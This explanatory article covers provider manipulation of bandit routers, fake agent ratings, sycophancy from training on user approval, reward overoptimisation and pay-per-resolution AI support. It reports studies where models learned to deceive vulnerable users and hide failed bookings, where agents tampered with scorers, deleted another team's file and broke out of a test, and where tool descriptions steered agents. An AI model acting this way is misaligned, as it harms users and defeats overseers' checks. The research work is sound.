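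Braverman and colleagues proved that this problem affects every algorithm with low regret in the adversarial setting, where an opponent may choose the result of each job. It arises even when providers can't see what others pass on, if they can see who gets each job. A provider that has received fewer jobs than the others can then pass on a tiny amount until the router evens out the work. As the number of jobs grows, the average amount the payer receives per job tends to zero.

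The theorem shows that such an equilibrium exists, but real providers might not find it. To find it without seeing one another's payments, they would have to know the algorithm and work out their chances of getting the next job. When there are many providers, the proof also requires the best provider to be only slightly better than the second best. Otherwise the best provider would earn more by competing than by taking an equal share.

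The researchers' own mechanism resembles an auction.

1. Each provider does one job, and the amount it passes on serves as its report of what its jobs are worth on average.
2. The router picks the provider with the highest report and demands the second-highest amount on each later job. If the provider ever passes on a different amount, the router stops using it for this work.
3. At the end, each provider gets some jobs whose rewards it can keep, and a higher report earns more of them.

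With A and B, the payer gets 0.8 per job and A keeps 0.2. A cannot lower its price by understating its value, because B's report sets the price. Although B expects to lose, the last step also gives it a reason to be honest. If B's jobs are worth μ on average and it reports w, it gives up w in the first step and later gets jobs worth μ(u + ln w), for a constant u. The later reward minus w is greatest when w = μ.

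No mechanism can guarantee the payer more than the second-best provider's value in every case. This one also learns only at the start, so it fails if providers change. Researchers have begun to design similar payment rules for AI services. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes one, by Cao and colleagues, that discourages AI model providers from misreporting their capabilities or inflating their bills.

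### Reconciling the two results

In Feng's model, providers can fake their quality but cannot change it, and the best provider always delivers its full value. In Braverman's model, every provider, including the best one, can hold back value on every job. Faking uses up a budget, but holding back increases the provider's income, so only the fear of losing work limits how much it holds back.

The outcome also depends on what providers know about each other. Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins (2023), in *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, studied providers that choose how much effort to put into each job and cannot see who gets the other jobs. They found that standard UCB and ε-greedy rules can then lead the best providers to give their top performance, as long as at least two providers can reach the top level and everyone knows what that level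 is. If nobody knows it, the payer can find it with an auction like Braverman's. If some providers act irrationally, the payer still gets about as much as the best honest provider would deliver without extra effort.

| | Feng and colleagues | Braverman and colleagues | Esmaeili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What providers can do | Fake results within a budget | Keep part of each job's value | Work more or less hard |
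| What they want | More jobs | More value kept | More jobs for less effort |
| What they see of rivals | Nothing | At least who gets each job | Nothing |
| Result under common rules | Losses in line with the budget | The payer may get almost nothing | The best providers can have reason to work hard |

If providers can adjust their quality, the payer has a reason to keep its routing decisions private, because a public list of who won each job would give providers the information they need to divide the work among themselves.

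### One provider, many names

UCB1 sends trial jobs to every new name, so a provider can get more work by registering several times. If B registers under nine names and A under one, B gets nine of the first ten jobs. After 1,000 jobs, B will have done about 870, instead of the 360 it would have done under one name, even if all its records are accurate. The payer's regret rises from about 18 to 43.

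*Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) proved that under UCB1 a provider can always gain by adding more copies of itself, whatever its rivals do. With enough copies of inferior providers, the router may spend the whole period exploring. If the router first picked an owner at random and then chose among that owner's names, providers would have no incentive to add copies, but bad providers would keep getting work.

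The solution applies UCB twice. The router first picks an owner using the combined record of all the owner's names, then picks one of those names. An owner's extra copies compete only with that owner's other names, and they make it harder for the router to find the owner's best service. Regret stays low when nobody replicates, and a variant keeps it fairly low even if some owners register unlimited copies anyway.

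This works only if the router knows which names share an owner, which is hard to establish where registration is cheap and anonymous. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a system of public registries where AI agents can list themselves and receive ratings. On the Ethereum blockchain, 446 transactions created 15,607 of the 32,343 listed agents. These figures show how easily one party can create many names. They don't show that anyone did so to win work, because many listings were empty placeholders and some platforms register agents for their customers.

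### Providers that never get a second chance

A router gets no data on how a job would have gone with another provider, just as a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This limit makes some errors last much longer than others. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes the same limit in routers that choose among AI models.

Suppose a simple router gives A and B ten trial jobs each and afterwards always follows the better record. A has a 37 percent chance of succeeding in five or fewer. If B does better in its trial, B gets the work, and its record settles near 55 percent. A's record stays at 50 percent or less, so A will probably never get another job. The payer gets 50 fewer successes per 1,000 jobs and can't see the mistake in its data.

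If a provider's early record is misleadingly good, the router sends it more jobs, and the results correct the record. If B succeeds in nine trial jobs and A in six, the router starts with B, but B's record soon falls below A's 60 percent and the router switches back to A.

Spoiling a rival's record therefore does more damage than inflating one's own. Suppose B makes A appear to succeed in only 50 percent of jobs. Over 100,000 jobs, UCB1 would still send A about 5,400, and B would have to spoil about 540 of those results. The payer would lose about 4,500 more successes than with honest records. If B instead faked 540 successes on its own record, the payer would lose only about 600 more than with honest records.

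The difference grows with the number of jobs, because UCB1 sends work less and less often to a provider that looks inferior. Feng and colleagues note that their reassuring result holds only if nobody can lower the best provider's record. Earlier research found that, without that restriction, an attacker can make UCB and ε-greedy fail on a constant share of jobs, using a total amount of manipulation that grows only with the logarithm of the number of jobs.

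One way to fill the gap is to estimate from old performance data how the models that were not chosen would have done. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) does this, and falls back on ordinary bandit learning when the estimates are unreliable. But old data may describe a service that has since changed. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, tracked companies that run the same publicly available AI models. Within 13 days, the cheapest acceptable company had changed in 4 of 17 comparisons, mostly because availability changed. A router in such a market has to keep testing the providers it is not using.

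### Routers for AI models

The companies in that study differed more than A and B do. Eleven of them ran the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, and their accuracy on one maths test ranged from 56 to 96 percent. Liang He and colleagues therefore built a router called FACET, which tests a cheap provider before sending it any customer requests. Until it passes, requests go to a trusted, more expensive provider.

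FACET depends on whoever marks the answers. The researchers replayed their measurements with a marker that favoured a weak provider by marking some of its wrong answers as right. The table shows the average share of requests sent to a provider below the minimum quality.

| Wrong answers marked right | Biased marker only | Tests with known answers | Known answers plus a 5% audit |
|---|---|---|---|
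| 50% | 0.79% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 70% | 4.33% | 0.31% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 72.6% | 4.97% | 0.43% |

In the invented example, B made only about 22 percent of its failures look like successes, and that was enough to beat A. FACET withstood much stronger bias because the weak provider was far below the required standard. When two providers are close in quality, a much smaller bias in the marker is enough to put the worse one ahead.

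The averages also hide rare but severe failures. In the worst of 40 runs at 90 percent bias, 99.4 percent of requests went to poor service despite tests with known answers. Adding the audit, which checked a random sample of the answers customers received, cut the worst case to 9.3 percent.

A provider that passed its tests and then got worse was harder to catch. At 90 percent bias, the software sent 37.4 percent of requests to poor service with the biased marker alone, 33.3 percent with known-answer tests added, and 7.1 percent with the audit as well. The tests helped little because they took place before the provider's quality fell.

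When a fifth of the marks were instead wrong at random, FACET sent at least 95 percent of requests to the trusted provider. Customers got good answers, but the total cost was about two and a half times as high. No provider in these experiments was trying to fool the marker, so the results show what would happen if one succeeded but not how hard that would be.

Even an honest provider can win work with poor answers if it is fast, because some routers add points for speed to points for quality. The *Latency-Quality Routing* study instead compares a provider's expected quality with the time it takes to answer. On one set of reasoning questions, this improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points over routers that added the two.

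### Choosing tools by their descriptions

Many AI agents choose tools without any record of results, relying instead on short descriptions usually written by the tools' developers. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how easily developers could exploit this. They gave AI models 258 requests, each with two tools that were identical except for an edit to one tool's description. They ran every request with the tools in both orders, because models tend to favour whichever comes first.

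One added sentence described the tool as the most effective for its purpose and said the model should use it whenever possible. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3 percent of cases and the original in 10.5 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, the figures were 66.9 and 8.5 percent. When several edits were combined, the edited tool got more than 11 times as much use as the original.

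Other claims affected some models more than others. When a tool was described as "actively maintained", GPT-4.1 used it more than four times as often as the original, while Qwen2.5-7B used it less than twice as often. Mentioning a famous company or person raised GPT-4.1's use of a tool by 9 to 44 percent and barely affected Qwen2.5-7B's. The direct sales pitch also worked when the researchers tested ten models together, though newer models may respond differently.

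The choice of tool hardly affected the results, since the two tools did the same thing. Results would suffer if the router chose a worse tool because it had a better description. A router that recorded results could eventually demote that tool, but it would first have to try the alternatives.

### Reputation scores for AI agents

ERC-8004 was meant to help agents judge strangers by their ratings. Xiong and colleagues collected its ratings on three blockchains from its launch in early 2026 until 13 May, more than 150,000 in all. At least 98.7 percent of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever used the agent.

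The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its standard score is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut its score to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent that, but one more perfect rating would still raise the median agent's score to 90. On the Base blockchain, adding a rating cost a median of $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times as much.

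To look for fake reviewers, the researchers traced which account first funded each reviewer's account. They flagged groups of reviewers that shared a funding source. These groups included 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base. One company may fund accounts for many real users, so shared funding does not prove fraud. But the largest groups also reused scores and labels across many agents, which looks automated.

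Without the flagged ratings, 86.8 percent of rated agents on Base would have no valid ratings left. Among agents with some valid ratings left, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study did not establish whether anyone lost money because of the flagged ratings. It recommends accepting ratings only from reviewers who can prove a payment or a completed task, using medians instead of averages, and limiting the influence of accounts that share a funder.

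Even if a usage-based ranking requires proof of payment, a provider can climb it by sending money between its own accounts, losing only the transaction fees. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that buyers made for online services through x402, a payment system designed for software.

Anduin instead looks for other buyers who use the same providers as the buyer seeking advice, and checks where else those buyers spend money. In its strictest version, a new provider's score cannot exceed what the buyer seeking advice has already spent with known providers. To raise its score, a dishonest provider must spend money with those known providers, and it does not get that money back.

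Ramji and colleagues tested this with simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers. With the version of Anduin that best predicted buyers' choices, manipulating the ratings cost the equivalent of 20 percent of those buyers' spending, compared with 0.9 percent for a common method that counts similar customers. For 23.6 percent of buyers, that version's top-ranked provider was the one they chose next, while a simple usage ranking did this for 3.7 percent. But predicting a buyer's choice doesn't show that the service is good. A new provider that shares no customers with the buyer's existing providers also gets no rating.

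## AI models trained on users' approval

A router uses ratings to choose among providers, but an AI company can also use them to change the provider, by training its model to give answers that people rate highly. An Amazon seller who wants five stars has to think of a way to get them, whereas reinforcement learning finds ways to raise a model's ratings by trial and error. The company may not learn what those ways are until users complain.

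### From a thumbs-up to a reward

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a separate reward model learns to give answers scores that predict people's choices. Under the standard formula, the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)), where s₁ and s₂ are the scores. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73 percent of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88 percent.

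The company then trains the chatbot to maximise its average score minus a penalty, β × KL. The KL divergence measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. The company includes the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for answers like the ones it was trained on.

With a thumbs-up button, users rate single answers instead of comparing them, but newer methods can train on those ratings too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that user ratings are attractive because they are free, fit the company's commercial interest in satisfied users, and could help it tailor answers to each person. However, users may reward answers that agree with them, and they often rate an answer before they know how well it has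 served them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also encouraged their doubts, anger and rash plans. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

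OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

In an invented example, a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval has a fifth of the weight, the frank answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If approval has two-fifths, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8. The order flips once approval has more than a third of the weight, so even when approval is a useful signal, a modest change in its weight can reverse which answer the model learns to prefer.

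The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial counted thumbs-up marks among its results, so it shared a weakness with the new reward, because a model that has learned to collect approval will do well on any test that counts approval. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because the test and trial results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

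How much the thumbs-up signal contributed to the problem is unclear. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI initially judged that these changes, together with the new signal, may have caused the damage. Neither of its accounts compares the update with a version trained without the new signal.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned to try some new models on volunteers first and to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, though measuring later delays the results, as it does in job training.

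### Simulated users who are easy to please

Williams and colleagues tested the effects of training a model on users' approval. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other AI models played users in four situations and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best and worst conversations, then repeated the process.

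| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | No mention of the error | To report a successful booking, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good short-term experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
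| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had almost never shown it before. The booking result carries over most easily to real services because no user, vulnerable or not, can mark down a failure they cannot see.

Realistically, not everyone in the therapy chats would reward bad advice, so the researchers ran versions in which only some users did, down to 2 percent. The model learned to identify those vulnerable users and give them bad advice, while still giving the others suitable advice. This earns more approval than treating everyone alike, since the other users would have marked the bad advice down. It also makes the problem hard to find, because if 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations should expect to see only two of them and has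 a 13 percent chance of seeing none.

The model identified these users from background notes, which another AI model had written at the researchers' request to hint at gullibility or dependence. Real users would give less obvious clues. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated feedback was also unrealistic in places, especially in the advice chats. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit a vulnerable minority when such clues are present, but not how many real users would give them or reward such answers.

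Neither of two attempted fixes fully worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on standard safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the resulting model sometimes manipulated users in subtler ways.

Competition can have a similar effect. Batu El and James Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models of about the same size to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences, again played by an AI model, chose between rival texts. The researchers then trained the models on the winning texts and checked what they wrote next for deception and other harms.

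| Setting | Gain in the measure | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The percentages show relative changes, so disinformation may still have been rare after nearly tripling. The simulated shoppers also never received a product. On a real marketplace, a deceived customer can return the goods or leave a one-star review, but the Amazon sellers who bought reviews profited for weeks before customers did so.

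### When the reward rises and quality falls

Training on approval often helps at first. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Share before training | Approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| Unhelpful | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering | 2% | 2 | −1 |

Before training, approval looks like a fair measure of true value. The correlation between them is 0.69, because nearly all the answers are either careful or unhelpful and users can tell those apart. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^(approval/β), then rescales the shares to total 100 percent. A smaller β means harder optimisation.

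| 1/β | Careful | Flattering | Average approval | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 49% | 2% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 68% | 8% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 70% | 21% | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 31% | 69% | 1.68 | −0.38 |

At first, approval rises mostly because careful answers replace unhelpful ones. Once few unhelpful answers are left, approval can rise further only through flattery. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and someone who tracks only approval will not notice it.

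Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised answers against the small models and used the large one to measure true quality. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, quality followed d(a − bd) when they picked the best of n answers, and d(a − b ln d) when they used reinforcement learning. The constants a and b depended on the reward model.

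With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, quality peaks at the best of about 150 answers, and the best of 22,000 is no better than the best of 6. Larger reward models and more training data allowed more optimisation before quality fell. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty helped about as much as stopping training early.

Those experiments date from 2022, and later work has found the same problem elsewhere. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reported similar curves for methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. In a more extreme case, Sahoo and Shenk (*Better Call Reward*, 2026) rewarded a model for legal answers that were long, cited many cases and used legal jargon. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent while the reward kept rising.

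The model gave a properly formatted answer to 90 percent of questions before training and 10.9 percent afterwards, apparently because its longer texts ran into a length limit before they reached the answer. The drop therefore does not clearly show that the model became worse at law. To check their first measure, the researchers also tracked correctness during training, with one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for none. This second measure did not reveal the collapse either. It barely moved, because a model that guesses yes or no at random averages about zero, the same score as a model that gives no answer.

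### Why rare, large errors matter most

In the example, flattering answers did the damage because approval scores overrated them by three points but were exactly right for all other answers. How far a measure can safely be optimised depends on how often it makes large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* works this out for a payer who keeps only the options with the highest measured scores, when the errors are unrelated to true quality.

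If errors are normally distributed, huge ones are so rare that a top score almost always reflects some real quality, so selecting harder remains useful. Selecting harder can do harm if errors have thick tails, such as those of a power law, as it could with the marking errors in the tutoring contract. If errors follow an exponential distribution and quality has an upper limit, quality stops improving beyond a certain score, and selecting harder than that neither helps nor harms.

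Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with quality. With normal errors, it stays informative until the payer is selecting roughly the best option in 50 billion, but with thick-tailed errors, it can become unreliable as soon as the payer selects less than the top 14 percent. If the errors are thick-tailed and the correlation is 0.9, the threshold is the top 49 percent. To select the top 1 percent safely with such errors, the payer would need a correlation of 0.99995.

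Errors that depend on quality can be even worse. If the errors for the worst options have the thickest tails, the expected quality of the selected options can fall without limit. A thinner tail does not always help. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) analyses a case where large errors go with low quality, and quality falls faster when the tail is thinner.

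Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso applied this reasoning to chatbots in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They proved that if a reward model's errors have thick tails, a chatbot can earn an enormous reward without becoming more useful, even while staying close to the original model by the KL measure. The open reward models they examined seemed to have thin tails. That is encouraging for KL penalties, but it is little evidence about errors that only a stronger model would find.

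Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot tell in advance where optimisation will turn harmful, so they should limit how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. They are right that data from before training cannot locate that point, as the correlation of 0.69 in the example shows. But a developer can look for it during training with a second measure whose errors differ from those of the first. OpenAI's user trial did not provide such a measure.

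### The finite-evaluation theorem

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that some gaming will survive any realistic improvement in measurement. They apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to AI, starting from five axioms they describe as hard to deny.

1. The quality of a piece of work has several dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers only some of them.
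3. Training works, so the system responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.
5. When a system has several tools, at least a fixed share of the possible pairs adds a dimension, such as whether it passes one tool's output correctly to the next.

In the model, the system acts as if a measured dimension had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one had the weight (1 − λ)w, where w is what the dimension is worth to the payer, r is its reward, and λ is how much the evaluation, rather than the payer's real aims, drives the system's behaviour. Every measured dimension gets the extra term λr, so effort moves away from the unmeasured ones. Wang and Huang prove from the first four axioms that unmeasured dimensions get too little effort and that total value falls below the best possible.

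The proof doesn't show how large the loss is. That depends heavily on λ. Suppose friendliness and accuracy are equally valuable, but the evaluation covers only friendliness and rewards it at its true value. If quality in each is the square root of the effort put into it, the best split of effort is half and half.

| λ | Share of effort on accuracy | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.1% |
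| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 23% |

The second axiom is the hardest to apply to real ratings, because the proof needs dimensions that earn no reward at all. Someone who rates a whole answer probably responds a little to most of what they notice. In the paper's equations, a single score that gave every dimension its correct weight would cause no distortion. Wang and Huang object that a single score gives the system only one dimension of feedback, but the system in their model also maximises a single sum. The axiom is safest to assume for qualities the rater cannot see, such as whether a booking went through.

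The fourth axiom matters only if dimensions compete. A programmer who makes code pass thorough tests usually makes it more reliable in other ways too, and Wang and Huang accept that this kind of overlap reduces the distortion.

Their method for predicting which qualities will suffer needs a correction, because only relative weights matter when resources are fixed. Contrary to their claim, a measured dimension does not always get too little effort when its reward is below its true worth. If the reward for friendliness in the example drops to 0.9 of its worth and λ is 0.5, friendliness still gets 78 percent of the effort, far more than half.

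Wang and Huang use the fifth axiom to argue that giving a model more tools makes gaming worse. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. A team that can test five dimensions per tool covers 91 percent of them with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. But if each tool interacts with only a handful of others, the number of dimensions grows in line with the number of tools and the team can keep up. Wang and Huang suggest testing their prediction by giving the same model more tools, but report no experiments.

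### How often AI agents cheat

The theorem doesn't show how large the problem is in current systems. Tests of AI agents give a partial answer, though these agents mostly game automatic checks instead of users. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with each rate averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. One agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

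| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these developers have to train on imperfect measures, yet their models' rates differ almost eightyfold. Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. This suggests that developers can reduce gaming a great deal, and that a more capable model does not have to cheat more. But the tracker compares finished products, which differ in more than their training, so it cannot show what caused the differences in rates. The estimates are also rough. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

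A low rate in one setting may not hold in another. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking puzzles, and 37.1 percent of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Strict instructions and a warning cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more under some of the instructions.

Other agents' behavior can also affect whether an AI agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on six leading models. A third of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Once agents had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, and 34 percent did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory in July 2026,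 when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the test's scorer.

Any such rate counts only the cheating that someone detects. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute calls its figures lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the agents' records may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks so that software, rather than a judge, can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable for the planted loopholes, but it does not cover loopholes the designers did not think of.

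### Staying close to a trusted model

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan propose a fix that starts from a new definition of reward hacking. The definition requires a reference model that behaves acceptably, such as the chatbot before reinforcement learning, and a reward that correlates with true value across that model's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if training on that reward produces a model with a lower true value than the reference model. In the example with three kinds of answer, training at 1/β = 4 is reward hacking because true value falls from 0.47 to −0.38. Training at 1/β = 2 is not, although true value has already passed its peak.

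The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure approval and value in standard deviations from their averages under the reference model, and let r be their correlation. Approval then splits into two parts:

approval = r × value + √(1 − r²) × Z

Z is everything that moves approval but is uncorrelated with value, such as flattery. Training can raise the average of Z only by changing how often the model gives each kind of answer, and by at most √χ². The chi-squared divergence χ² is the sum of p²/q over all the kinds, minus 1, where q is a kind's share before training and p its share afterwards. Therefore:

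gain in value ≥ (gain in approval − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

If the model in the example gave only careful answers, χ² would be 1.04 and approval would rise by 0.87 standard deviations. The formula then guarantees that value rises by at least 0.20. If the model gave only flattering answers, approval would rise by 2.7 standard deviations, but χ² would be 49 and the formula would subtract 5.0, so it would not guarantee any rise in value.

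Laidlaw and his coauthors therefore recommend training on approval minus a penalty proportional to √χ². With the penalty set by their formula, the model in the example gives 91 percent careful answers, 9 percent flattering ones and no unhelpful ones. Value rises to 0.82, while no KL penalty raises it above about 0.60. KL penalizes a shift to all flattering answers 5.5 times as heavily as a shift to all careful ones, and χ² penalizes it 47 times as heavily. A χ² penalty therefore does more to keep a rare behavior from becoming common.

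The χ² divergence should also be better than the KL divergence at catching targeted manipulation. Suppose 2 percent of users are vulnerable, and the original model gives them harmful encouragement once in 1,000 replies. If the trained model does so in every reply to them and treats everyone else as before, the χ² divergence is about 20, but the KL divergence is only 0.14 because it averages over all users.

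For tasks with many steps, the researchers compare the situations the two models reach as well as the actions they choose. A slight change in steering, repeated often enough, can take a car off the road even though each action looks normal. They tested the method in four realistic settings, including traffic control and chatbot training, and found that it prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty.

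The method keeps the trained model close to the behavior of a reference model, which must already be acceptable. It penalizes an excellent kind of answer that the reference almost never gives as much as it penalizes flattery. The right size of penalty also depends on r, which a developer can estimate only by measuring true value on a sample of answers. Someone has to check whether those answers were good, because thumbs-up marks don't measure that.

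## Customer-service AI paid per resolved conversation

Customer service is the main field in which companies sell an AI system's work by results. The buyer, a business, connects an AI agent to its chat window or support email to answer customers' questions, and pays a fixed price for each conversation that counts as resolved. Many customers leave without saying whether an answer worked, so the contract needs a rule for whether those conversations count. The vendor usually writes that rule, applies it and bills the buyer.

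### How far it has spread

Intercom, a customer-service software company, launched its AI agent Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom expected each resolution to cost $1.21 to deliver, so it lost money at first and made it back as costs fell. Its rival Zendesk charges about $2 per resolution, or $1.50 for buyers who commit to a volume, according to The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*. In April 2026 HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, switched from charging $1.00 for every conversation to charging $0.50 for each resolved one. At the 65 percent resolution rate reported in MarTech's *HubSpot moves to outcome-based pricing for some Breeze AI agents*, the bill for 1,000 conversations fell from $1,000 to $325.

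Not every vendor charges by outcome. Salesforce first charged $2 per conversation regardless of the result, then added a price of about 10 cents per action, which buyers pay even when the action fails. TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* cites a May 2026 survey in which 43 percent of buyers preferred to pay by usage and 27 percent by outcome. Rike and Buchanan report that 23 percent of companies building AI products use outcome pricing, up from 18 percent six months earlier.

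OpenAI has mostly charged by the amount of text its models process, so customers pay for failed attempts too. In August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that some large customers could pay only for completed tasks, such as handling a support request. OpenAI has not announced the offer, and its prices and definition of a completed task are unknown.

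### What Fin's rules reward

Intercom bills for two kinds of resolution by Fin, according to Fin's help pages. It counts a resolution as confirmed when the customer replies that the answer helped, and as assumed when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. After 24 hours of silence, Intercom assumes the customer has left. It charges at most once per conversation.

| What happens | Charge | What the rule rewards |
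|---|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | $0.99 | Helpful answers, and any wording that gets a thank-you |
| The customer is silent for 24 hours after an answer | $0.99 | Answers that end the conversation, helpful or not |
| The customer is frustrated and leaves without asking for more help | $0.99 | The same, even though the answer failed |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | None | Answering at once instead of asking |
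| The customer asks for a person, or Fin notices frustration and hands over | None | Putting off the handover |
| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | Refunded | Answers that last, unless the customer returns some other way |

The third column describes Intercom's financial interest, which may differ from what Fin does. For example, Fin hands frustrated customers to a person by default, even though Intercom earns nothing from those handoffs.

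The rule on clarifying questions protects buyers from paying for a question nobody answered, but it makes guessing more profitable. Suppose 100 customers write vague messages, and 20 of them will leave after Fin's first reply, whatever it is. Intercom collects $19.80 from those 20 if Fin guesses at an answer, and nothing if Fin asks what they meant. Asking brings in more money than guessing only if it leads to more than 20 extra resolutions among the other 80.

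Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a conversation can still count as resolved after the customer asks for a person, if the buyer has set Fin to collect information before the handover and the customer stops replying without giving it. Intercom also sells a version of Fin that screens sales prospects. It charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospect meets the buyer's criteria and $0.99 when Fin rejects one, so Intercom earns about ten times as much from a lenient decision as from a strict one. Leniency is riskier in sales than in support, though, because the buyer's sales staff would soon notice a run of poor prospects.

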